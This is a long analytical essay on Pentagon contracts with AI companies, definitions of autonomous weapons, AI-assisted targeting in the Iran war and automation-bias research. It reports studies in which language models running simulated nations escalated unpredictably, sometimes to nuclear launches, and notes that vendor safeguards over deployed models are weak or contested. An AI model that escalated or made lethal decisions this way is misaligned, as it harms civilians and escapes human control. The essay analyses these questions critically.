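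The comparison has some merit, because the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could not technically enforce its limit and could not directly see what the Pentagon did with Claude. But OpenAI's claim that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device is doubtful, because a drone can receive orders by radio from a model in a data centre. That is the most natural example of "directing" in the clause.

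Amodei was harsher in a message to his staff on the day of the deal, calling OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". The Information later published the message. Amodei had just lost a customer to OpenAI, which is a reason to discount the remark, but his motives don't determine whether the controls work.

On 2 March OpenAI announced additional wording on surveillance that it had worked out with the department. The new text forbids intentional use of the system for domestic surveillance of Americans and specifies that this includes deliberate tracking with commercially bought data. It still begins with a reference to applicable law, but the prohibition no longer depends on another rule requiring restraint. The negotiators were evidently able to write a more direct prohibition when both sides wanted one, but the update made no similar change to the weapons clause.

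### Whether the date freezes the directive

OpenAI also argues that its contract refers to the laws and policies on autonomous weapons as they exist today, so use of its models must meet current standards even if the law changes or the Pentagon loosens its policy. Katrina Mulligan, who runs its national security partnerships, said the company intended "applicable law" to mean the law at the time of signing. The question became practical in June, when Trump ordered an update of the directive.

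Howard and Versweyveld think OpenAI is wrong, and they argue mostly from Supreme Court cases. In 1871 a railway gave a couple named Mottley free travel for life to settle an injury claim. Congress banned free passes in 1906, and the Court held in 1911 that the railway no longer had to honour the promise. In the *Winstar* case of 1996, savings banks had promised to comply with all applicable statutes and regulations. Howard and Versweyveld say the Court read this as a duty to obey later laws too, and that the only remaining question was whether the government owed damages for the change.

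The Mottley case is weaker support than it looks, because a later law made it illegal for the railway to keep its promise. If the Pentagon relaxes its directive, it can still legally keep a promise to follow the stricter 2023 version. A buyer can agree not to do things that the law allows, as the Pentagon did when it accepted Anthropic's limits.

*Winstar* is closer because it concerned the meaning of such a reference. Howard and Versweyveld also point out that lawyers who want to fix the law as of the date of signing can use a freezing clause, which is found mainly in international investment agreements. The published OpenAI text has none, and the experts Howard and Versweyveld consulted had never seen one in an American government contract.

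Only the sentence about testing includes a date. The restriction on directing weapons refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy" without one, and the ordinary meaning of that phrase seems to be whatever law and policy are in force when somebody uses the system. A court might well hold the Pentagon to the 2023 testing standard, since "must" looks like an obligation, although Howard and Versweyveld read the testing sentence as only a description of the directive.

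Even if OpenAI won this point completely, it would gain little on autonomous weapons. Keeping the 2023 directive in force would preserve its testing rules and perhaps its senior review, but would not require human control, because the directive never did.

### What Google and xAI accepted

Google signed a deal for classified work in late April 2026. The Next Web reported that the deal lets the Pentagon use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose". A day before Google confirmed it, more than 580 employees urged the company's chief executive to refuse such an arrangement.

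The parties to the contract agree that Gemini "is not intended for, and should not be used for" autonomous weapons, expressly including target selection, or mass surveillance inside the United States, without "appropriate human oversight and control". This is the only published clause that names target selection, the step where a language model is most likely to contribute. Read literally, it covers a system that picks which launchers to strike, even if other software fires the missiles.

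Google's verbs are weaker than OpenAI's, however. In a contract, "should not" is usually advice, while "shall not" or "will not" would be a duty. "Not intended for" is the language of a product warning, and may do more to protect Google from blame after an accident than to restrain the Pentagon. The final phrase also allows autonomous weapons with "appropriate" oversight. The Pentagon's directive uses the same word about human judgment and doesn't define it.

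Google cannot insist on its own reading of the agreement. Citing The Information, eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'* reports that the agreement gives the company no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". Google apparently must also help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. OpenAI, by contrast, says it keeps full control over its safeguards.

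Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, complained that the company was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). That may be slightly too strong, since a clause both parties have agreed to can still influence how a court reads the rest of a contract. But the language appears to do little to limit what a commander may do with Gemini. Google says that providing access to its commercial models on standard terms is a responsible way to support national security.

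Google has been more cautious about what its own engineers build. Tom's Hardware reports that the company left a $100 million Pentagon competition for voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones after an internal ethics review. The withdrawal does not restrict what the Pentagon does with Gemini under the April agreement.

Tech Newsday's *Google signs Pentagon AI deal despite internal employee opposition* lists xAI with OpenAI as having signed a similar agreement for classified use, but xAI does not seem to have published the wording. Its public policy has no clause on conventional weapons, so it doesn't indicate what the agreement might say about them.

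| Company | General permission | Limit on autonomous weapons | What lifts the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, terms before the break | Most military uses, under a special usage policy | No "lethal autonomous warfare" | An exception from the company, by Michael's account |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | "all lawful purposes" | GPT will not "independently direct" them | The absence of any rule requiring human control |
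| Google, April 2026 | "any lawful government purpose" | Gemini "should not be used for" them, including target selection | "appropriate human oversight and control" |
| xAI | Classified use | Not public | Not public |

Axios noted that Google and OpenAI both said publicly that they had the same red lines against using AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Anthropic could have described its limit in almost the same words, but only Anthropic's limit would clearly have stopped the Pentagon from doing something that American law and policy allowed. The Pentagon no longer buys from Anthropic.

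### The June memorandum on contracts

NSPM-11, the June memorandum that also ordered the directive's update, extended the pressure from new contracts to existing ones. It instructs the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. This includes contracts under which such a company is only a subcontractor, as Anthropic was when the Pentagon used Claude through a partner's platform. Agencies may grant waivers for up to a year where national security requires it, and must report each waiver to two of the president's senior advisers within 30 days.

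Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's note for clients, interprets this as an order to drop AI companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products. Officials will probably apply it that way, but the memorandum does not mention usage policies or the phrase "any lawful use". It favours removing "unnecessary barriers" to adoption, and an official could easily count a weapons exclusion as one. A company could reply that a limit the Pentagon agreed to is a term of the deal, not a pattern of misconduct.

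The memorandum allows agencies to end contracts "for default or for convenience". Default normally means that the supplier has broken the agreement, which a company does not do by insisting on a clause in its contract. To terminate for convenience, an agency need only judge that ending the contract is in the government's interest, so this would be the easier way to drop a vendor whose terms it dislikes.

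A separate passage requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company has the capability to prevent the use of an AI system on which missions depend, to disable or degrade it, or to change it materially "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". It is unclear whether the quoted phrase applies to the whole list or only to the changes. If it applies only to the changes, a vendor must have no ability to block its system, even with the government's consent.

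The rule seems to be aimed at Anthropic, which Michael had accused of being able to disable Claude mid-operation. But Anthropic's limit was purely contractual, and the evidence before Judge Lin was that the company could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. The rule fits OpenAI's arrangement better, because OpenAI hosts the model and runs classifiers, which it updates at its own discretion, to prevent some uses. Read strictly, the memorandum prohibits the safeguard that OpenAI offered as its main answer to critics of its contract. OpenAI's deal predates the memorandum, so the two sides may have changed the terms since then, or the Pentagon may regard filters it has agreed to as permissible.

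### The case for leaving the rules to the government

The Pentagon's best argument is about who is accountable for the use of force. Joel Thayer, quoted in the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but says it cannot embed itself in military systems and still keep "a private veto over lawful operations". The institute, a conservative think tank, supported the government in the appeals court. Voters can remove a president, Congress can cut off money for a weapon, and a court-martial can punish an officer who misuses one, but none of these checks applies to a software company's directors when they decide what "fully autonomous" means.

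A headquarters that used Claude, GPT and Gemini together would have to work with three different limits on autonomous weapons, all containing undefined words. An officer who has ten minutes before a launcher moves needs to know which uses are permitted, and one set of rules from the officer's own department is easier to learn. Suppliers are also hard to replace quickly. Hegseth allowed up to six months to remove Claude, which suggests how much a vendor's terms could matter in a wartime disagreement.

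Anthropic had stressed that it had no remote switch, but the appeals court's majority replied that the department needs new versions of a model and that each version carries whatever behaviour the company has trained into it. A conventional arms manufacturer has less influence of this sort, because missiles aren't trained in ways that could make them refuse a mission.

Amodei conceded in writing that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he offered to help it move to another supplier. But he defended a limit that both sides knew about in advance, which resembles an ordinary term of sale more than a veto. "Veto" better describes the real-time exceptions in Michael's account.

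The accountability argument supports the government's right to decide what its forces do, but it does not establish that a particular company must sell to them. Both sides accepted in court that the Pentagon could buy elsewhere. Judge Henderson worried that the next supplier would have to agree to the Secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". If refusing carries that risk, a company's acceptance of "any lawful use" is weaker evidence that it thinks the term is right.

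Voters also have little direct influence over the rules on autonomous weapons. The main American rule is a Pentagon directive that the department can rewrite without a vote in Congress. A supporter of the Pentagon could fairly answer that this is a reason for Congress to legislate, not for vendors to set the limits.

The disagreement over reliability should be easier to settle, because it is partly a question of fact. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers already test each new Claude model before operational use, and the directive requires realistic testing of autonomous weapons. If a model passed, Amodei's main objection would be much weaker. Anthropic could reply that such tests compare answers to sample prompts, and that the rare failures that kill the wrong people may not appear until a model is used in combat. Neither side seems to have proposed a reliability standard that both would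 accept, though the joint research Anthropic offered might have produced one.

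## Ten uses tested against the definitions and the clauses

In each of the ten imaginary uses below, a general-purpose model does one job for an armed force. Five rules apply to each use: two official definitions, the limits that Anthropic and OpenAI set for the Pentagon, and a general ban on weapons work.

### How the tests work

Directive 3000.09 and the report from the Geneva talks don't ban autonomous weapons, so neither excludes any use by itself. To compare them with the companies' rules, the first two columns of the table apply a hypothetical clause that forbids customers to use a company's model as part of an autonomous weapon, as defined in one of those documents. "Excluded" in these columns means that the clause would prohibit the use, though the Pentagon might still approve it.

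The first test uses the definitions in Directive 3000.09, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The second uses paragraph 25 of the September 2026 report and the interpretation that the chair, Robert in den Bosch, recorded before the group adopted the report.

Anthropic's clause is not public, so the third test uses Amodei's description of fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate the selection and engagement of targets. The fourth test is OpenAI's published clause. Its first half limits the independent direction of autonomous weapons, and its second half limits other high-stakes decisions that need a person's approval. The fifth is an invented ban, simpler than either company's usage policy, that forbids customers to use the model to develop, produce or use weapons.

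Some details of the uses affect the verdicts. When the model ranks targets, the officer's approval sends the targets straight to the weapons, and no gun crew checks them again. Nobody watches the radar hunt or the swarm after launch. Every weapon except the cyber attack carries explosives or fires shells.

### The verdicts

A dagger (†) marks a verdict that depends on contract wording, a definition or a military rule that is not public.

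| What the model does | Directive 3000.09 | Geneva text | Anthropic's "fully autonomous" | OpenAI's clause | General weapons ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Summarises sensor reports | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| 2. Ranks targets; an officer approves each | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Unclear |
| 3. Ranks targets; an officer approves 200 in one action | Allowed | Unclear | Allowed† | Unclear† | Unclear |
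| 4. Assigns drones to approved targets and times the strikes | Allowed | Unclear | Allowed | Allowed | Excluded |
| 5. Finishes an attack on a vehicle an operator chose, after the link fails | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Excluded |
| 6. Searches an area for any radar of one type and strikes it | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded† | Allowed† | Excluded |
| 7. Fires a ship's gun at incoming missiles while a sailor can veto | Excluded | Excluded | Allowed† | Allowed | Excluded |
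| 8. Turns a spoken order into instructions for a swarm that picks its own targets | Excluded | Unclear | Unclear† | Allowed† | Excluded |
| 9. Writes a seeker's software | Allowed | Allowed | Unclear† | Allowed | Excluded |
| 10. Chooses and launches a cyber attack | Allowed | Unclear | Unclear† | Unclear† | Unclear |

The summaries are the only use on which all five tests agree. The directive does not apply to systems that are not weapon systems, and Amodei lists intelligence analysis among the Pentagon's existing uses of Claude. But a model that condenses 300 reports into one page could leave out the one that mentions children near the launcher, and an officer who never sees that report may approve the strike. None of the five rules covers this kind of influence.

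OpenAI's clause doesn't clearly exclude any of the ten uses.

### Two hundred targets in one action

The directive lets a semi-autonomous weapon engage "individual targets" that an operator has selected, and it doesn't limit how many the operator may select at once. Each of the 200 entries has its own position, and no attack happens unless the officer acts on the list. On that basis, the weapons remain semi-autonomous.

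An officer who approves the list without opening it has not identified any targets, so a strict reader could object that the model "selected" them and the officer released the weapons. The permissive reading is stronger, because the directive reserves only the decision for the operator. But that reading treats an officer who studied every entry the same as one who studied none.

The Geneva text is harder to apply. According to the United Nations transcript, in den Bosch distinguished "a set of potential targets", which leaves a weapon inside the definition, from a specific group that the people planning or carrying out the attack "have themselves determined". The model's list fits neither description well. The doubt comes from the word "themselves", because the people did not put the group together, as they would have if they had picked out a tank formation. But the targets are no longer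 only potential, since the weapons will strike all 200 and the model has nothing left to choose. The officer's approval also counts as some intervention, and the definition covers only systems that can act without any.

Amodei's wording allows the use because a single approval means humans are not out of the loop "entirely". Anthropic's actual clause might apply differently if the list was approved unread.

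Under OpenAI's clause, the answer depends on the operation's rules of engagement. If they require a person to approve every strike, it matters whether one action approving 200 strikes counts as 200 approvals or as one. If it counts as one, the model has arguably taken over most of the decisions. These rules are seldom public, so an outsider can't tell.

The verdicts would be the same for a list of 20 entries or 2,000, because no test depends on the number of entries. Even when the officer approves targets one by one, it is unclear whether the general ban applies, since choosing what a weapon will hit is a large part of using it but is not the same as firing it. A ban that names targeting, as Anthropic's public policy does, comes closer to excluding both forms of ranking.

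### Assigning drones to approved targets

An officer has approved twelve launchers, and the model decides which drone attacks which launcher and when. The directive lists "timing of when to fire" among the functions a semi-autonomous weapon may automate. The list doesn't include matching drones to targets, but it is open-ended. The weapons remain semi-autonomous because people chose the launchers.

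The word "capable" in the Geneva text leaves room for doubt. A general-purpose model could choose a target if somebody asked it to, unlike a program written only to match drones with targets. With access to the sensor reports and one changed instruction, the model might pick the launchers as well as schedule the attacks, and in this use it is already connected to the drones. Because the definition depends on capability and not on purpose, a literal reading would make the whole arrangement an autonomous weapon even though an officer approved all twelve launchers.

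Engineers could remove most of the doubt with a lock outside the model that makes a drone reject any target an officer hasn't approved. The system would then be unable to attack alone. An instruction telling the model to use only approved targets would be much weaker evidence, because an operator could delete it and the model might not follow it.

The directive mostly avoids this problem because a semi-autonomous weapon need only be "intended" to engage targets that an operator has selected. CSIS's proposal would bring the problem into American policy by defining an autonomous weapon as any agent, including software that commands munitions, that is "capable of selecting and engaging targets" without further human intervention. For CSIS, the main consequence would be that the Pentagon's testing and accountability rules apply to the software. A company that copied the definition into a ban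 would risk forbidding the scheduling too.

### Finishing an attack after the link fails

An operator selects a truck as a drone's target, jamming cuts the connection, and an onboard model steers the drone the rest of the way. Wood and colleagues discuss this use as "last mile targeting". All the tests except the general ban allow it, since a person chose the truck.

The model may still face a difficult decision. If the truck drives behind a barn and two similar trucks come out, the model has to work out which one the operator meant. The directive lets a semi-autonomous weapon do this kind of identification, and the operator's choice of target still stands. If the model picks the wrong truck, the result is an unintended engagement. If the drone can't finish the attack within the intended time and area, the directive requires it to stop or ask the operator. Without a link it can't ask, so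 it must stop.

The Geneva definition covers only systems that can identify, select *and* engage targets without a person's intervention. The drone only identifies and engages by itself, so it falls outside. A U.S. Senate bill joins the same three verbs with "or", defining an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, or engage targets without further intervention by or communication with" an operator. The drone would qualify because it engages without communication. So would an ordinary homing missile that nobody can redirect after launch, unless another part of the bill exempts it. A company that wanted to copy a definition from legislation would first have to check whether it uses "and" or "or".

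OpenAI's clause permits the use. But the company supplies its models only through the cloud, which should prevent it, because a model in a data centre cannot steer a drone that has lost its connection.

### The radar hunt and the ship's gun

In the radar hunt, an officer draws a box on a map, names a type of radar and launches the weapon. Both official definitions cover this weapon because a type of target is not a specific group of targets.

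Anthropic's limit probably excludes it too, if "out of the loop entirely" refers to each attack. The unpublished clause may settle the point.

OpenAI's clause gives the opposite result. The model is independently directing an autonomous weapon, but the clause forbids that only where some rule "requires human control", and the directive doesn't. The clause therefore permits the hunt unless the officials who approved the weapon attached such a condition. Both companies describe autonomous weapons as a red line, but their clauses give different results here, mainly because of the word "requires".

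The ICRC proposes limiting targets to military objectives by nature. Even a treaty with that limit might permit the radar hunt, since military radars are such objectives. An army would still have to meet the report's other requirements, among which the ICRC highlights paragraph 39(c), on predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. For a general-purpose model, these could be a bigger obstacle than the definition. If such a model strikes a weather radar by mistake, investigators may not be able to establish why it classified the signal as military.

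For the ship's gun, only the result under Anthropic's limit changes. Both official definitions include the gun because they cover supervised weapons, but Anthropic's limit allows it because a sailor has a veto, so humans are not "entirely" out of the loop. OpenAI's clause also allows it, since the model is hardly acting independently while a sailor supervises, and no rule seems to require more control. OpenAI's broader red line against directing autonomous weapons would exclude the gun if "autonomous" has the directive's meaning.

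A company that adopted either official definition would therefore forbid a kind of weapon that navies have relied on since 1980. It could avoid this by also adopting the directive's exemptions, in a clause that forbids customers to use the model in any autonomous weapon that needs senior review. That clause would forbid the radar hunt and the swarm but allow the gun, which is exempt because it defends a crewed ship against sudden attacks and fires only at equipment. However, the Pentagon could change the exemptions, and the clause would need to specify whether a weapon still counts as needing review after the deputy secretary has waived the review.

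The Geneva text has no such list of exemptions, but the December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS left open "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems", and ship defences would be an obvious candidate.

### Translating an order for a swarm

An officer says, "Clear the ridge of launchers before dawn." An AI model turns this order into a search area, a target description and a time limit, and a swarm of drones finds and attacks the launchers without further instruction. Both official definitions clearly cover the swarm, but it is less clear whether the model is part of it.

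The directive answers this fairly well, because it sets requirements for a weapon's human-machine interface, including how operators switch the weapon's functions on and off. A model that receives the order and sets up the drones is part of that interface. The Geneva text covers components "operating together" with a weapon. It is unclear whether the model operates together with the swarm, because it finishes its work before the drones launch and the swarm might accept typed orders just as well.

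Amodei objected that current models are not reliable enough "to power" fully autonomous weapons. The translator doesn't power the drones' targeting, though a translation error could send them to the wrong ridge. If, as Anthropic wrote in its court brief, the contract forbade use "in connection with" lethal autonomous warfare, the contract would exclude the translator.

Whether OpenAI's clause applies depends partly on how much the model adds to the officer's order. If it only converts the officer's words into coordinates, the officer is directing the swarm. But the officer said nothing about lorries parked beside the launchers or about what to do if the ridge turns out to be empty. The model has to ask about these or decide for itself, and the more it decides, the more independently it directs the weapons. In practice, the condition about human control probably makes this argument unnecessary,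 as it does for the radar hunt.

### Writing a seeker's software

A seeker is the part of a missile or drone that finds the target and homes in on it. In this use, a model writes the seeker's code, engineers test the code, and the model has no further role. The official definitions describe a finished weapon, and the model is not part of that weapon, even if the seeker goes into one that hunts radars by itself. The directive still requires the weapon's developers to verify and test the software, whoever wrote it.

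OpenAI's clause allows the work because writing code for a weapon is not directing it. Anthropic's position depends on the weapon and on the same unpublished words as in the case of translation for the swarm. Code for a missile that follows a target chosen by an operator should be acceptable to Anthropic, because Amodei called partially autonomous weapons vital.

Only the general ban clearly excludes the seeker's software, because the ban contains the word "develop". It would also exclude the code for a fully hand-guided missile.

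### Choosing and launching a cyber attack

In the last use, the model studies an enemy's air-defence network, chooses a server, and launches an attack without human approval. It selects and attacks the target by itself, as the drone does in the radar hunt. But the directive does not apply to "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities", so a clause that adopted its rules would not prohibit the attack.

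Under the Geneva text, the answer depends on whether malicious code is a weapon and whether the system could kill. Switching off a radar display is unlikely to kill anyone directly, but the same model might be able to cut a hospital's electricity, and the definition is based on what a system can do. The invented ban also leaves "weapons" undefined. Anthropic's special terms for the Pentagon permitted offensive cyber operations, and Amodei named cyber operations among the military's existing uses of Claude, but neither source makes clear whether Claude could launch an attack with no person involved.

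OpenAI's clause may be the strictest of the five here. Its first half probably doesn't apply, since the directive it cites leaves out cyber capabilities, but its second half isn't limited to weapons. If military orders reserve the launch of a cyber attack for a commander, the model isn't allowed to make that decision, but it can still find the weakness, write the code and recommend when to strike.

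## Target lists and recommendations that a person approves

If an officer approves each target on a machine-generated list, the attack falls outside official definitions of an autonomous weapon and outside the limits that Anthropic and OpenAI negotiated with the Pentagon. American forces appear to have fought the 2026 war with Iran partly in this way, so there is now some evidence of how much difference the approval makes.

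### How Maven and a language model fit together

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to have software search drone video. It led to the Maven Smart System, a platform from the data company Palantir. A defence official described a newer layer to MIT Technology Review on 12 March 2026. According to a summary on daily.dev, a news site for programmers, the Pentagon might use chatbots, possibly including ChatGPT and Grok, to rank targets by priority, and people would vet the results. The chatbots would work on top of Maven's computer vision, which already identifies targets in drone footage. The official described a possible use, so the account is not evidence that either model has ranked a real target.

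The Pentagon hasn't published how Maven passes material to a language model, but the hunt for the missile launcher illustrates how the process would probably work.

The platform takes in drone video, satellite pictures, intercepted messages and old target files, each with a place and a time. A vision model draws a box around a long vehicle, for example, and attaches a label and a score, such as "launcher, 0.62". The score measures how well the picture matches the model's training examples, and it may differ a good deal from the chance that the label is right. The platform combines detections that seem to be of the same object into one record. Manson and Chang (2026) report in the Bloomberg article *Anthropic CEO Doesn't Know If Claude Used in Iran School Strike* that Claude and other tools in Maven help to generate "points of interest", a weaker term than "targets".

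The language model then receives the records as text, along with the commander's priorities, such as launchers before fuel and nothing within 500 metres of a clinic. It returns the records in order of priority. An engineer can inspect a formula with fixed weights to see why one target came above another, but a language model has no such formula, and its order may change if someone rewords the priorities or shuffles the records. Uncertainty can also be lost in the wording, as when a score of 0.62 becomes "probable launcher" in the record and then "launcher" in the one-page summary.

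For the top entries, the system pairs each target with a weapon. Dedicated programs estimate blast and flight time better than a chatbot does, so a sensible design would have the model call those programs and write up the comparison. The model can also draft the justification, which explains why the vehicle is a military objective and what harm to civilians the staff expect. If the model that ranked the launcher first also writes the justification, the officer reads a fluent argument for the ranking even when the ranking is bad. The screen may not show reasons to doubt the ranking, such as an old photograph or a conflicting report.

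Finally the officer approves the target, rejects it or asks for more, without seeing the launchers that the model left off the list.

In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, said that planners used to pick a target and have software propose a way to destroy it, a task he considers fairly simple. Now, he said, they ask the software which targets are the right ones to attack, what to attack them with, and how to put the kill chains together.

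### What is known about Iran and Venezuela

There is good evidence that US Central Command, which ran the operation in the Iran war, used Maven, and that Maven included Claude. Manson and Chang report both, and the Pentagon said in September that it had stopped using Anthropic's products inside Maven, which is consistent with their reporting. Cameron Stanley confirmed in a sworn declaration that US forces used AI to strike targets in Iran, though the declaration doesn't establish which model was used for which task.

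The public doesn't know what part Claude played in any particular strike, and apparently Anthropic doesn't either. Amodei told Bloomberg in June that the company had no access and didn't know exactly how the military had used its models. The New Republic's *Claude Is Guilt-Ridden About the War* reports that Claude expressed regret about having helped select targets in Iran, and that it mixed up the targets. But a chatbot answering a journalist has no record of what another copy did on a classified network. It can draw only on news reports and the question itself, so its regret isn't evidence of what happened.

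Less is known about the Venezuela case. In January 2026 American forces seized President Nicolás Maduro in a raid, and daily.dev's summary describes Claude's use in Venezuela only as reported. No public account seems to establish whether Claude translated messages, helped plan the route or did something closer to the shooting. Fortune wrote in February that Anthropic's terms also banned "lethal" or "kinetic" uses, and that direct involvement in gunfire during the raid would probably have broken them. Judge Lin's later account mentions no such ban, but she found that Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions during the negotiations. Fortune may have described one of those restrictions. If so, a use that breached the contract in January might have been acceptable under the terms Anthropic was offering a few weeks later.

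### Speed and staff numbers

Central Command has advertised the pace of the Iran campaign. Manson and Chang give its figures as 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 by 6 April, and Stanley gives a figure of 2,000 in the first 96 hours. By these figures, US forces struck about 1,000 targets in the three days after the first, or some 330 a day, and roughly 11,000 in the 34 days from then until 6 April, or a little over 320 a day.

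The first day was therefore about three times as busy as a typical later day. Planners had probably prepared many of the opening targets beforehand, so the figure of 1,000 is poor evidence of how fast AI can find new ones. The later rate is better evidence, because a campaign uses up its prepared targets. But Central Command hasn't published how many of the 13,000 came through Claude, or what rate the same staff would have managed without it.

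The other often-quoted figure, a team of 20 doing the work of 2,000, is older than the war. It comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), Emelia Probasco's study of how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Probasco found that the corps' targeting cell of about 20 people performed comparably to the cell of more than 2,000 that served in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. But the corps achieved this in exercises, with no enemy fire and tidier data, and the study appeared before Claude was available on classified networks.

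If the figure holds in war, some of the 1,980 people no longer involved would have copied coordinates from one system into another, and losing that work matters little. Others would have been specialists who might have objected. Clark points out that conventional planning has checks and balances because it involves many people with different expertise. A lawyer, a weapons specialist and an analyst who knows the town can each stop a bad target. A model may take the same factors into account, Clark said, but it is almost impossible to understand how it reached its decision.

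Cutting staff also leaves less time for review. If a cell of 20 people worked 12-hour shifts and did nothing but review targets, it could spend about 44 minutes of one person's time on each target at 330 targets a day, and about 14 minutes at 1,000 a day. But a real cell also has to watch the weather, brief commanders and answer the phone, and if two people must check each target, the time halves. The American pace alone probably doesn't rule out a serious review, but whether one takes place depends on how many of the staff a commander assigns to it.

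### The school in Minab

On 28 February, the first day of the war, a missile hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. Bloomberg reports that an estimated 120 children were killed, while The New Republic reports more than 150 deaths, including adults. When Bloomberg published in June, the Pentagon was investigating and had not publicly accepted responsibility.

The cause remains uncertain. News Times' *Use of AI for Iran school bombing doesn't violate Anthropic's 'red lines'* (2026) describes the weapon as an American Tomahawk and relays a report that outdated data in Palantir's software had led to the choice of target. The article doesn't identify who found this, so it is more a lead than a finding. If the report is right, the error may have entered the system long before anyone used a language model. A model could also easily pass the error on, since a ranking program that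 receives a file marked "military site" has no basis for rejecting the label unless it has newer information to compare it with.

Bloomberg's interviewer asked Amodei whether Claude had played a role in the strike. Amodei said he didn't know, called the strike "a really terrible thing to happen", and said that the use had not violated Anthropic's policies. He thought the military had obeyed Anthropic's principle that "a human makes the final decision", and said the strike showed why the principle mattered.

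He was almost certainly right about the contract. A cruise missile that flies to a building a person chose in advance isn't a fully autonomous weapon under any definition in use, even if Claude had put the school at the top of a target list and drafted the justification for striking it.

Amodei's second claim is harder to defend. If Anthropic doesn't know how the military used its models, it can't know from its own evidence that a person made the decision, or how carefully. Amodei was trusting the Pentagon to follow its normal procedures, which is reasonable, but he should have said so. The strike is also an odd illustration of why the principle matters, because if a person did make the final decision, the principle was followed and the missile still hit the school. The case is at least as good an argument for better human decisions as for requiring a human decision.

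### Does approval amount to control?

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, warned in the Bloomberg article that targeting could become so fast that human decisions would be little more than a "rubber stamp". Psychologists have tested similar predictions about human behaviour for decades in research on automation bias.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simplified flying task with on-screen gauges that were always correct. Some students also had a computer aid that called out events and recommended actions, but it occasionally missed an event or recommended the wrong action. When the aid missed an event, students who had it responded about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students with no aid. When the aid recommended something that the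 gauges contradicted, students followed it in roughly two-thirds of cases.

In a more recent experiment, described in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues had volunteers control a simulated armed drone. Pictures of targets flashed up with symbols that marked them as enemies or civilians. Then one picture returned without its symbol, and the volunteer had to decide whether to fire. A robot gave its opinion, which was random, and the volunteer could then change the answer. Volunteers were right about 70 per cent of the time at first and about half the time after hearing the robot, because they usually reversed themselves when it disagreed. Beforehand, the researchers had shown them pictures of children and of the destruction after drone strikes, and had urged them to take the task seriously.

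Neither group closely resembles a targeting staff. The volunteers had no training, no colleagues and only a glimpse of each picture, while a military analyst may have hours of video and a file on the building. Expertise may help. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least knowledge of AI tended to distrust it, people with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and reliance levelled off among those who knew more. An army that gives its officers a short course on the new chatbot could leave them with just enough knowledge to rely on it too much.

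The experiments should also be read with caution because deferring to advice is a mistake only if the advice is worse than the reviewer's own judgment. Suppose five targets on a list of 100 are wrong, and a reviewer working alone classifies 70 per cent correctly. If the reviewer rejects every entry that looks wrong, they will remove three or four of the five mistakes, but also about 28 of the 95 correct targets. A commander who sees those results will tell the reviewer to stop interfering. The reviewer is still useful if wrongly striking a school matters far more than missing a launcher, as the law of war implies it should. But a reviewer who knows something the model doesn't is much more useful, and spending more time with the same screen won't provide that knowledge.

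### Reviews in Gaza

The best-known account of very short reviews comes from Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham wrote in +972 Magazine about a system called Lavender, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. Lavender rated how likely people in Gaza were to be militants, and the officers said it had at one point marked as many as 37,000 people. It was a machine-learning classifier, and nothing in the account suggests it was a general-purpose model.

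According to Abraham's sources, staff checked a sample by hand early in the war and found the system right about 90 per cent of the time, after which the army allowed its wide use. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mostly to confirm that the person was male. If the 10 per cent error rate held across all 37,000 people marked, about 3,700 were marked wrongly, and checking their sex would have caught only the women among them.

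The Israeli military rejected the account. It said it had no AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether somebody is one, that its software only helps analysts cross-check intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. Both accounts could be partly true, since an army can require independent examinations that tired officers under pressure don't carry out. Abraham's evidence is anonymous testimony, and outsiders have no logs to check it against.

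Even if every disputed detail of Abraham's account were right and a general-purpose model had produced the ratings, Anthropic's limit would not have covered the system, because a person authorised each attack. OpenAI's principles for approved customers come closer to prohibiting a 20-second review.

### Language models in war games

Most public research on language models in military decisions has not measured targeting. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues simulated eight countries, all run by the same model, which chose actions ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack over 14 simulated days. They tested five models this way. All five escalated in some runs, in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a model launched nuclear weapons.

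*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared how language models and 214 national security experts played through the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices broadly agreed with the experts' but differed significantly in particular actions, and the simulated discussions among advisers showed much less disagreement than the real ones. This bears directly on Clark's worry, because a model that plays several staff officers may not reproduce the arguments that make a staff useful.

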